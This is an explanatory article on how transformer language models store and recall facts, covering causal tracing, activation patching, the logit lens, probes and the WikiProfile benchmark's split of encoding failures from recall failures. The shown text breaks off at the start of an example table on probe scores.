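# How factual recall fails inside transformer language models

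## How a transformer recalls a fact

In factual recall, a language model produces a true statement using only what it learned in training, without consulting a search engine or document. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models reliably complete with "Seattle". Training adjusted each model's billions of weights until the model predicted text well, and in the process the link between the Space Needle and Seattle was stored somewhere in those weights.

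A wrong answer can come from an encoding failure, where the model does not store the fact, or a recall failure, where some test can show that the model stores the fact but it still answers wrongly. A user who asks for the capital of Canada and gets "Toronto" cannot tell which happened. More training on the fact might fix an encoding failure, but fixing a recall failure requires repairing the step that went wrong, and finding that step requires some understanding of how successful recall works.

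Researchers usually split a fact into three parts: the subject (Canada), the relation (capital) and the attribute (Ottawa). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute.

### One prompt through the layers

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, use the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for which the correct next word is "Apple". They study two transformers, the network design behind most current language models. GPT-2 XL, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. GPT-J, released by the research group EleutherAI in 2021, has 6 billion weights and 28 layers. Both are small by today's standards, but their weights are public, which experiments of this kind require.

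The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in these two models). Suppose for simplicity that each of the five words here is one token. A lookup table, the embedding matrix, turns every token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. The five vectors then pass up through the layers side by side, and each layer adds two things to each of them:

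x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, a(l) is what that layer's attention heads add to it, and m(l) is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) adds. The running vector x is called the residual stream. Layers can only add to it, but what a layer adds can cancel an earlier contribution.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector over the last token, "by", and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "Apple" is the most probable next token if its logit is the highest. The vector over "by" began as only the embedding of that word, so all the information that points to Apple has to reach that position by the end of the last layer.

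Attention heads are the only parts of the network that move information from one token position to another. A head at a given position computes weights for that position and all earlier ones by comparing the vectors there. It takes a weighted sum of those vectors, transforms the sum with its own matrices, and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. A head "attends to" a token when it puts a large weight on it. Later positions always get zero weight because the model adds minus infinity to their scores before the softmax that produces the weights. For example, a head at "Music" cannot draw on "owned", which comes later, but a head at "by" can draw on both. The term a(l) is the sum of the outputs of all heads in layer l.

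An MLP layer works on each position separately and has no access to the others, except through what attention has already brought in. It multiplies the vector by one large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second large matrix to get back to the original size. (In GPT-2 XL the MLP layer receives the vector after the same layer's attention output has been added; in GPT-J the two run in parallel.)

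### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so they are a natural place to look for stored facts. An earlier paper with the same lead author, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading them that most later work on factual recall takes for granted. Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP layer is a sum:

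MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + f(x·k₃) v₃ + …

Each k is a row of the first matrix and acts as a key, and x·k measures how well the incoming vector x matches it. Each v is the corresponding row of the second matrix and acts as the value paired with that key. In the model they examined, the function f turns negative matches into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer therefore adds a large multiple of v to the residual stream when x matches k strongly, and none of v when x does not match.

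Their evidence came from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in every layer. They drew 160 keys at random, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage's ending in the word "substitutes". Keys from layer 10 upwards responded more often to meaning, for example to passages about television shows.

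The values were harder to interpret than the keys. Each value can be read as a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the actual next word of the key's best-matching training passage for about 3.5% of the pairs. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real but weak, and it almost disappears in the lower layers. A typical input also activates hundreds of pairs per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single pair, so the layer's output blends the values of multiple pairs.

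None of this shows that one pair stores one fact. The patterns in that study were things like time ranges and "part of" constructions, not the ownership of companies. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole second matrix as the memory, with a fact stored as a link between a pattern of many activations and one output vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the pair-by-pair reading, writing the MLP layer as this sum and analysing it value by value.

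### Tools for looking inside

Researchers have two kinds of tools for studying what happens between the prompt and the answer. Some translate an internal vector into something a person can read, and others change a vector and measure the effect on the output.

The logit lens belongs with the translators. It takes a vector h from some intermediate layer and applies the model's own output step to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

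LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] · W_U

where W_U is the output matrix and LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model always applies before it. The formula follows from the way the residual stream works. The final vector equals h plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those later additions to zero. Applied to the vector over "by" at layer 30, it returns a ranking of all 50,000 tokens, in which one can look up how high "Apple" stands at that depth.

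In some models the raw version gives nonsense for most layers, partly because intermediate layers may represent the same thing differently from the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small trained adjustment per layer, a matrix A and a vector b:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

The model stays frozen during this training. The adjustment is trained to bring the lens's distribution over words as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The training doesn't use the true answers, so the adjustment is unlikely to learn facts that the model lacks.

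A probe is a small classifier, often just one linear layer, that researchers train on labeled vectors from inside a model. To build a probe for correctness, they run the model on many questions, save a vector from each run, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the mark from the vector. A probe can detect properties that have no word in the model's vocabulary, but it can also pick up information in the vector that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

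Ablation is the simplest of the interventions. The experimenter removes a component's output and sees what stops working. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

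Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces a vector with one from another run. For example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal vectors. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", a prompt that differs only in the landmark, and overwrite the vector at one chosen place with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carries information about which landmark it is. Components that only register that the sentence is in English, or that it concerns a location, receive the same input in both runs, so patching them does not change the answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend measuring the shift as a difference of logits, here "Paris" minus "Rome". They rescale it so that 0 stands for the unpatched run and 1 for a complete switch to the other answer.

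The direction of the patch affects what one can conclude. Copying a vector from a working run into a damaged one tests whether that vector is enough to restore the answer. Copying from the damaged run into the working one tests whether the original vector is necessary. The two tests can disagree when more than one component is involved. If an answer depends on two components together, breaking either one destroys it, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. If the components are substitutes for each other, repairing either one restores the answer, but breaking only one doesn't destroy it.

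### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Geva and colleagues (2023) used these tools to work out how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J get from a prompt to its attribute. Applied to the Beats Music example, their account is as follows.

In a process called subject enrichment, the early and middle layers add information about Beats Music to its last token, "Music". This happens at "Music" because it is the only token in the name that can attend to the whole name. In GPT-2 XL, one of the values that the layer 20 MLP adds most strongly at this token has "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS", "cloud" and "software" among its top words. Since "is owned by" comes later in the text, nothing computed at this token depends on the relation, so the network has to load many attributes at once, most of which aren't needed for this prompt.

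Meanwhile, information about the relation moves from "owned" to the last position, "by", in the early layers. In measurements of how much each position influences the final prediction at each layer, "owned" mattered in the first few layers and then faded, while across the dataset the subject's tokens stayed relevant through about the first two thirds of the layers.

The last step is attribute extraction. In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" attend to "Music" and retrieve "Apple". The vector over "by" now contains the relation and acts as a query. Together with the heads' weights, it determines which of the loaded attributes the heads retrieve.

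They tested this account on 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, all from CounterFact, a set of factual statements that Meng and colleagues compiled. Here, "the relation tokens" means every token that is not part of the subject.

#### When the information moves

To find out when information reaches the last position, the researchers blocked that position from attending to the subject or to the relation tokens. They did this by adding minus infinity to the relevant attention scores, which is also how the model is kept from attending to later text. They blocked a window of 9 consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, then slid the window up the network. They used a window because information could bypass a single blocked layer through neighboring layers.

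Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the relation tokens cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop at lower layers. The relation tokens had their effect before the subject tokens whether the subject came at the start of the sentence or later.

The 60% figure is too high. GPT-style models are disrupted when the last position can't attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, and the first token is often part of the subject. When the researchers left the first position unblocked, the effect of blocking the subject was at most 40%. For GPT-J, the effect of blocking relation tokens in layers 5 to 20 shrank from around 20% to under 5%. The two peaks still appeared at separate depths, so the order of events looks reliable, but the exact effect sizes do not.

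In another check, blocking attention from the prompt's last position to all the subject tokens except the last one usually left the prediction intact. Blocking attention to the subject's last token typically weakened the prediction by 50 to 100%.

#### What the subject vector contains

Next they applied the logit lens to the vector at that last subject token at every layer and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. To measure how many of these related to the subject, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, removed common words and fragments, and kept the rest as a list of candidate attributes, a little over a thousand per subject. The share of the top 50 that appears on the list rises through the layers to nearly 50%. At other positions in the prompt, it stays well below that. The attributes don't come from the subject's token embeddings, since the average of those embeddings scores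 only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

The build-up is visible in individual names. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2 XL's top words at layer 25 include "Jr", "senior" and "Clarence". By layer 35 they include "hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers". An enriched vector can also contain misleading words, which the measure counts because it tracks association rather than truth. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the list at layer 40 contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

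To find which components load information about the subject, the researchers set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten layers in a row, then did the same with the attention outputs. They measured the share of related words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the early MLP outputs cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This fits the view of MLP layers as memories, but it somewhat overstates their role, because every layer above a zeroed one also receives abnormal input.

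#### How the attribute gets out

If attention heads fetch the attribute, their output at the last position ought to point to it. So the researchers took the combined attention output of each layer, translated it into words, and checked whether the top word matched the model's final answer. They call a match an extraction event. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of the prompts had an event in at least one layer, and in GPT-J 76.7% did, which is where the summary figure of about 70% comes from. The events cluster in the layers where blocking the subject did the most harm. The same check on MLP outputs gave much lower rates. They repeated the attention check with various positions blocked:

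| Condition | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Relation tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the last subject token and the last position left open | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLP output, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41% |

Blocking either the subject or the relation tokens cuts the extraction rate by roughly half or more, which is consistent with the idea that extraction needs both. The fourth row shows the rate when only the two positions that the account treats as central are left open. In GPT-2 XL, this preserves more extraction than blocking the subject or the relation tokens does, which the researchers take as a sign that the critical information is concentrated at those two positions. In GPT-J, it preserves less than blocking the relation tokens does, so the concentration is less clear in that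 model.

Extraction also promotes the correct attribute over other candidates, rather than just copying the top-ranked word from the subject vector. At extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the correct attribute ranks first in the attention output, but its average rank in the subject vector that the attention heads read from is 999.5.

The researchers used patching to test whether extraction depends on enrichment. In the input to the attention heads of later layers, they replaced the current subject vectors with older ones, taken from the embeddings or from layers 1, 5, 10 or 20. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Old vectors for the relation tokens reduced the rate less, provided they had been through at least one layer. The rate was about 5% with bare embeddings and 59% with vectors from layer 1. The subject therefore needs many more layers of processing than the relation, which is ready almost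 at once.

Some attention heads store information as well as moving it. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the researchers found a head whose own weights link a token of the subject to the attribute. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple". About 150 heads in GPT-2 XL hold links that were used in this way, most of them between layers 24 and 45. The attention weights therefore store some of the model's information about a subject, and a fact may be stored in more than one place.

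In nearly a third of GPT-2 XL's correct answers, no layer's attention output ranked the answer first. Some of these cases may involve MLP layers. Others may not depend on any single decisive step. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that the answer tends to emerge from several partial contributions, some tied to the subject and some to the relation, which make it the top prediction only when added together.

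### Causal tracing

A year before the three-step account, Meng and colleagues approached the same question differently, asking which internal vectors, if restored, could recover the correct answer after it had been disrupted. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt and three runs of the model.

In the clean run, the model gets a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves every internal vector. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, three times as large as the normal spread of embedding values. The noise obscures which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run repeats the corrupted run but restores the clean vector at one position and one layer. The indirect effect of that vector is the amount of lost probability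 that the model recovers. Repeating this for every position and layer maps where the fact passes through the model.

They applied it to 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model gave the right token a probability of 27.0% on average, and the noise reduced this to about 8.5%. The last position of the prompt stood out on the map in the late layers, as expected, because the model outputs its answer there. The last token of the subject also stood out, in the middle layers. Restoring one vector at that token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

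They then separated the contributions of MLP and attention. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored runs of ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

A further experiment linked the effect to computation in the MLP layers. The team froze the MLP outputs at the subject token in their corrupted state, then restored the clean vector as before. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention produced no such pattern. A clean subject vector low in the network therefore helps only because later MLP layers process it into a form the model can use. In higher layers that processing is already done, so the vector no longer depends on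 them.

From this, the team proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs memorised properties of it. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the prompt's last token. The team saw a broadly similar pattern in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, though in both models attention at the subject's last token played a larger part in the first layers.

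Some individual prompts were exceptions. For naming the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", at the start of the name. Measuring only the last subject token would have missed it.

Causal tracing and the three-step account agree on the main points. In both, the decisive processing of the subject happens at its last token, mostly in MLP layers, and attention later brings the result to the end of the prompt. But Meng and colleagues point to the middle layers, while Geva and colleagues stress that the early MLP layers matter too.

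Some of that difference probably comes from what each team measured. Causal tracing measures the probability of one particular answer, while the share of related words covers everything loosely connected with the subject, and such associations could well build up sooner than a specific fact. Both teams also isolated the MLPs in blocks of about ten layers, so neither could trace its result to a single layer. The height of the middle-layer peak depends partly on the kind of corruption. It was two to five times lower when Zhang and Nanda swapped in another subject instead of adding noise.

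The two proposals differ more substantially on the role of attention. In the earlier one, attention copies what the MLP layers have assembled, while in the later one, attention heads select one attribute from many and sometimes supply the link between subject and attribute from their own weights. The average rank of 999.5 supports selection, because simply copying the subject vector would also carry over hundreds of higher-ranked words.

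All of these studies, however, selected prompts based on how well the model recalled the answer. Meng and colleagues traced statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model's top next token was the correct attribute, and Chughtai and colleagues kept those for which it ranked among the top ten. This is a sensible way to study how recall works, but it excludes failures. If a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Sony", the vector at "Music" may never have contained Apple. Alternatively, the heads may have retrieved a different attribute, or "Apple" may have reached the last position and then been overtaken in the final layers. Averages over successful recall cannot show which of these failures is common, or whether wrong answers follow the same three steps at all.

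## Testing by questions whether a model stores a fact

A single wrong answer doesn't show whether a model failed to encode a fact or failed to recall it, so researchers need more evidence before they look for the step that went wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but names the wrong band when asked who played its first gig there. An answer marked wrong may also be an unlucky draw, since chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, or a correct answer that a grader rejected because of its wording.

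Asking more questions about the same fact helps determine whether the model stores it. A tester can repeat the question, reword it, offer a choice of answers, or prompt the model to continue the text it probably learned the fact from. These tests don't require access to the weights, so they work on closed frontier models as well as open ones. A correct answer that would be hard to guess suggests that the model stores the fact, but a run of wrong answers supports only a provisional conclusion that the model failed to encode it, because a different question might have worked.

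### Repeating the question and changing the prompt

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted facts by repeatedly questioning three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They took questions from the standard collections TriviaQA and Natural Questions and gathered six answers to each, one by always taking the most probable token and five by random sampling. They counted the model as ignorant of a fact if none of the six contained the correct answer, and the fact as well known if all six did. They set aside everything in between, where the cause of an error is harder to establish.

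They then asked about the well-known facts again under four different prompts. The first was an instruction to be factual and precise. The second put the request in the voice of an invented person. The third, which contained typing errors, described a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. The fourth began with three wrong question-and-answer pairs, such as one giving helium as the element with the symbol H. Depending on the model and the question set, the models made errors on 4 to 14% of the well-known facts under the first three prompts and on 11 to 24% after the wrong examples. For instance, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be factual.

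To try to correct the errors, the team added a further instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" and retested 500 examples of each kind. This corrected 9 to 51% of the errors on well-known facts, but only 0.8 to 3.2% of those on facts the model had never answered correctly.

The way the facts were selected explains part of this large difference. Every well-known fact had already produced six correct answers under an ordinary prompt, so almost any change of wording should recover some correct answers. The added instruction also nearly repeats the first of the four prompts, yet it corrected 17 to 34% of the errors made under that prompt, and other wordings worked about as well. Many of these answers are probably so unstable that any small change to the prompt can flip them.

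The errors also differ from model to model. On TriviaQA, the sets of facts that two models know well overlap by about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Among facts that both models know, their errors overlap by only 0.1 to 0.36 across the two question sets. Researchers therefore can't use one list of hard-to-recall facts for every model.

### Correct answers marked as wrong

Simhi and colleagues tested knowledge by letting the model write at most five tokens and looking for the exact correct answer among them. Rules like this are objective and easy to apply, but they can fail a model that uses up the limit on an introductory phrase before reaching the right answer.

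In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on multiple-choice medical questions, meaning that they trained finished models further on this narrower set of examples. The target response was the correct option with an explanation. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better on medical questions, but its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. The model appeared to have lost about a third of its general knowledge.

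To test whether the model stored the facts, the team asked about the same ones in open and multiple-choice questions. The exact-match score on the open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions barely changed. The first token of the correct answer also remained the model's top prediction about as often as before.

They then checked 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had apparently answered incorrectly. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the answer's format or verbosity. A typical answer started with the right word and continued into an explanation, a habit the model may well have learned from the medical training examples. Some of the remaining answers named the wrong thing. When the team put four worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90.0% of the 300 questions correctly.

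These percentages apply to facts that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, so they don't measure how many ordinary errors come from the scoring method. But they show that an exact-match score alone isn't enough evidence that a model has lost a fact. Many newer studies, including one by Calderon and colleagues, use a second language model as the grader, which can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form.

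### Recognizing an answer and producing it

Multiple-choice questions avoid most formatting trouble, but they are easier because the model only has to pick out the correct answer, and random guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. A related format asks whether a proposed answer is true. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models facts that could not have appeared in their earlier training, to compare how the ability to judge an answer and the ability to produce one develop.

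In one experiment, researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They fine-tuned models from four open families, using two sizes from each, with between 3 and 14 billion weights. After every pass through the training data, they tested whether the model could produce the answer, accept it when proposed, and reject a false alternative. The verification score averages the last two results, so a model that always says yes scores only 50%.

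In every model, verification improved before generation did. At some points in training, models verified well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. When the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed while verification declined more slowly, so the gap reopened.

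Recognition tests can also mislead. In another experiment, the team trained the model on a fact with its answer changed. The model then produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as true. A "yes" may therefore mean only that the subject and the proposed attribute appeared together in training. Accepting the right answer is weak evidence of storage unless the model also rejects plausible wrong ones.

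Only the companies that build frontier models control their training data, so the team compared topics and years with more or less web coverage. GPT 5.4 produced the correct final score for about half of the basketball games tested from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Producing half of the scores is more impressive, because guessing would give 50% on verification but almost no exact scores. Both abilities were unreliable for older games and good for recent ones. This matches the order in the fine-tuning experiments, although web coverage is only a rough guide to a model's training data.

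### WikiProfile

The most extensive test by questions is WikiProfile, a benchmark by Calderon and colleagues with ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models with and without thinking and collected eight answers to every question. Thinking here means writing intermediate text before the final answer, which a model can be trained or prompted to do.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two of the ten questions about this fact use its source text, a Wikipedia passage. In the first, the model gets the passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the second, the model gets the same passage, but with a question about the bassist's name in place of the unfinished ending.

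Four more questions come without the passage. Two are direct and ask for the bassist, one in words close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. The other two are reversed and name Paterson and ask for the band, again in two wordings. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

A grading model marks each answer. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

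Partly correct and unclear answers are left out of the grade, so a model that gives three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four unclear ones gets 3/4 = 0.75. A fact counts as encoded if at least one of the two questions with the passage has a grade above 0.5, always measured without thinking. It counts as known only if all four direct and reverse questions have grades above 0.5.

Suppose a model scores 0.75 on completing the passage about Love and Money, so the fact counts as encoded. Which of five profiles it falls into depends on the other questions:

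- If all four direct and reverse questions score above 0.5 without thinking, the profile is direct recall.
- If one of the reverse questions scores only 3/8, the model doesn't know the fact. If thinking lifts all four above 0.5, the profile is recall with thinking.
- If at least one of the four still fails with thinking, it is a recall failure.

If the model had failed both questions asked with the passage, the fact would count as an encoding failure, unless the model had answered all four questions correctly with thinking. The fact would then be classified as inference without encoding, because the model may have worked out or guessed the answer. This result can also occur when the passage test misses a stored fact.

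WikiProfile's recall failures therefore include only the facts that a model can't recall even with thinking. When thinking is off, the model also fails to recall the facts that it recalls only with thinking. The shares for some of the models are as follows.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
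| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. When they answer without thinking, they fail to recall about a quarter to a third of all facts despite having encoded them. (Calderon and colleagues report 25–33% in their introduction and 26–34% in their results.) Not every large commercial model encodes as many facts, since GPT-5.2 encodes 92.1%.

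In the open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% as models grow from 1 to 27 billion weights. Recall failures rise from 13% to about 32%, mainly because a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the smallest model encodes few.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. They used page views as a proxy for how often a fact occurs in training text, which outsiders can't count. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalls 63.3% of the rare facts it encodes and 84.6% of the popular ones. The gap in recall is about four times the gap in encoding. These results suggest that, for frontier models on these facts, access is a bigger problem than limited storage, which earlier work usually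 blamed for errors on rare facts.

Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on the direction of the question. Berglund and colleagues earlier described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, but both reverse questions for only 74%. Twelve of the 13 models show a similar drop. The drop mostly disappears with multiple choice, and nine models do better on the reverse questions in that format.

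The team argues from this that models store the association in both directions and fail only to recall it in one. Multiple choice can't quite establish that, because the options include the answer. The reverse question about Bobby Paterson lists Love and Money among its options, so a model that can only get from the band to its bassist could still pick the right one. The result shows that the two names are linked somewhere in the model, but the link may run only one way.

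### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that are encoded but not directly known. It helps most where direct recall is weakest. For GPT-5, it adds 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, shrinking the gap from 9 points to 2.

In the Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights, which the team only prompted to reason, thinking produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts more often but made the models less consistent. A plausible explanation is that thinking made their answers more varied, so a correct one was more likely to turn up. That explanation doesn't fit the models trained to think, because more variety should scatter correct answers, and theirs became more consistent from one attempt to the next.

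Thinking might also help by letting the model work the answer out from other facts. But the team points out that thinking recovers a much smaller share of the facts the model does not encode (the paper gives both 5–15% and 5–20%) than of those it does. The facts also need no chain of reasoning. The team concludes that thinking mainly helps the model find what it has stored, but accepts that a model lacking one fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer.

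Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully change the number of correct answers from GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Davidson and colleagues varied the amount of thinking. Davidson and colleagues also asked about things like share prices, game scores and lottery numbers, where recalling related facts is unlikely to help much.

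### How far the definitions decide the result

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Calderon and colleagues argue that one success is enough to show storage, while a model that really knows a fact should still answer correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes. That is reasonable, but these definitions themselves make it more likely that a fact will be counted as a recall failure.

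To estimate how strong the effect could be, suppose that all six questions are equally hard and that a model passes each with 90% probability, independently of the others. It would then pass at least one of the two encoding tests for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts, and all four knowledge tests for 0.9⁴ = 66%. A gap of 33 points would appear even though the passage made no question easier. In reality, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the effect must be smaller, though it could still be considerable.

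In the published figures, GPT-5 directly recalls about 65% of the facts it encodes if it must answer both direct questions and also recall the fact in the reverse direction. The share is 82.9% with only the two direct questions, so the reverse requirement accounts for roughly half of the shortfall. The encoding tests never cover the reverse direction, since both ask for the same answer as the direct questions. Anyone who regards the reversed link as a separate piece of knowledge would count some of the failures in that direction as encoding failures.

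The other concern is that a correct answer might partly be a guess based on the passage, which has a median length of 100 words. The passage about Love and Money, for example, includes the fact that they came from Glasgow and the names of the other members. To limit guessing, the team measured encoding with the models' thinking turned off and had a language model screen out answers that were easy to infer. It was instructed, for example, to reject "Iran" as the completion of a passage about the Strait of Hormuz that includes the strait's Persian name. Gemma 3 1B encodes only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model can't guess most of them. A stronger model might guess more, and the screening doesn't measure how many. The team could estimate this by giving models similar passages about events after their training ended and counting the correct completions.

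The team tested many of its other choices:

- Encoding remained nearly complete in frontier models when the threshold for a pass rose from 0.5 to 0.99, and thinking still recovered more than 10% of all facts at every threshold.
- A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
- With eight answers per question, resampling changed the share of facts passing a test by no more than about half a percentage point either way.
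- Different ways of handling unclear answers gave similar profiles.
- Reverse questions remained harder when the comparison included facts that were not encoded, and when it controlled for the type of answer.

None of these checks swaps "any" and "all", or measures guessing from the passage.

They also found no significant difference between formal and everyday wordings in 104 statistical tests. This result is compatible with the sensitivity to prompts that Simhi and colleagues report. The tests compared overall success rates, which stay the same if rewording makes a model fail to recall some facts but recall as many others. Simhi and colleagues also changed the text around the question, sometimes by adding false answers, while WikiProfile rewords only the question.

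A harder problem is that storage may be a matter of degree. In experiments by Davidson and colleagues, when a model could verify a fact but not produce it, it had often seen the fact too few times, and more training closed the gap. A rare Wikipedia fact could likewise be stored too weakly for a bare question but strongly enough for a passage full of cues. WikiProfile would class this as a failure of recall, and Calderon and colleagues expect most future gains to come from better use of stored knowledge, but more exposure during training might fix it just as well. Questions alone can't easily separate weak storage from poor access, because extra cues would help in either case. Probes, which read a model's internal vectors, offer a different kind of evidence, but only for models whose weights are available.

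## Testing by internal states whether a model stores a fact

A probe can score an answer that the model never gives. The tester puts a question and a candidate answer into the model's input, as though the model had just written that answer, and saves a vector from one of the layers. A probe trained on other questions turns the vector into a score for how likely the answer is to be correct. The tester repeats this for many candidates and ranks them by score. If a model answers "Toronto" when asked for Canada's capital, but "Ottawa" ranks above every other city, the model's internal states still separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

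Researchers disagree about how much this proves. The model may store the fact and fail to use it, or the probe may have detected something else, such as how natural an answer looks. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that models store facts they don't express. It begins by defining what it means for a model to know a fact.

### Knowledge as a ranking

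Their definition compares answers in pairs. A question has a set of correct answers, which includes different wordings of the same answer, and a set of plausible wrong ones. The degree of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

A tie between a correct and a wrong answer counts as a failure. If every correct answer outscores every wrong one, K = 1 and the model has full knowledge of the question, written K* = 1. Otherwise K* = 0. The complete definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments use only one wording because scoring takes a lot of compute.

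K depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens, while an internal score can use any vector inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically reliable margin.

Suppose a model gives these invented scores to five answers to "What is the capital of Canada?":

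| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
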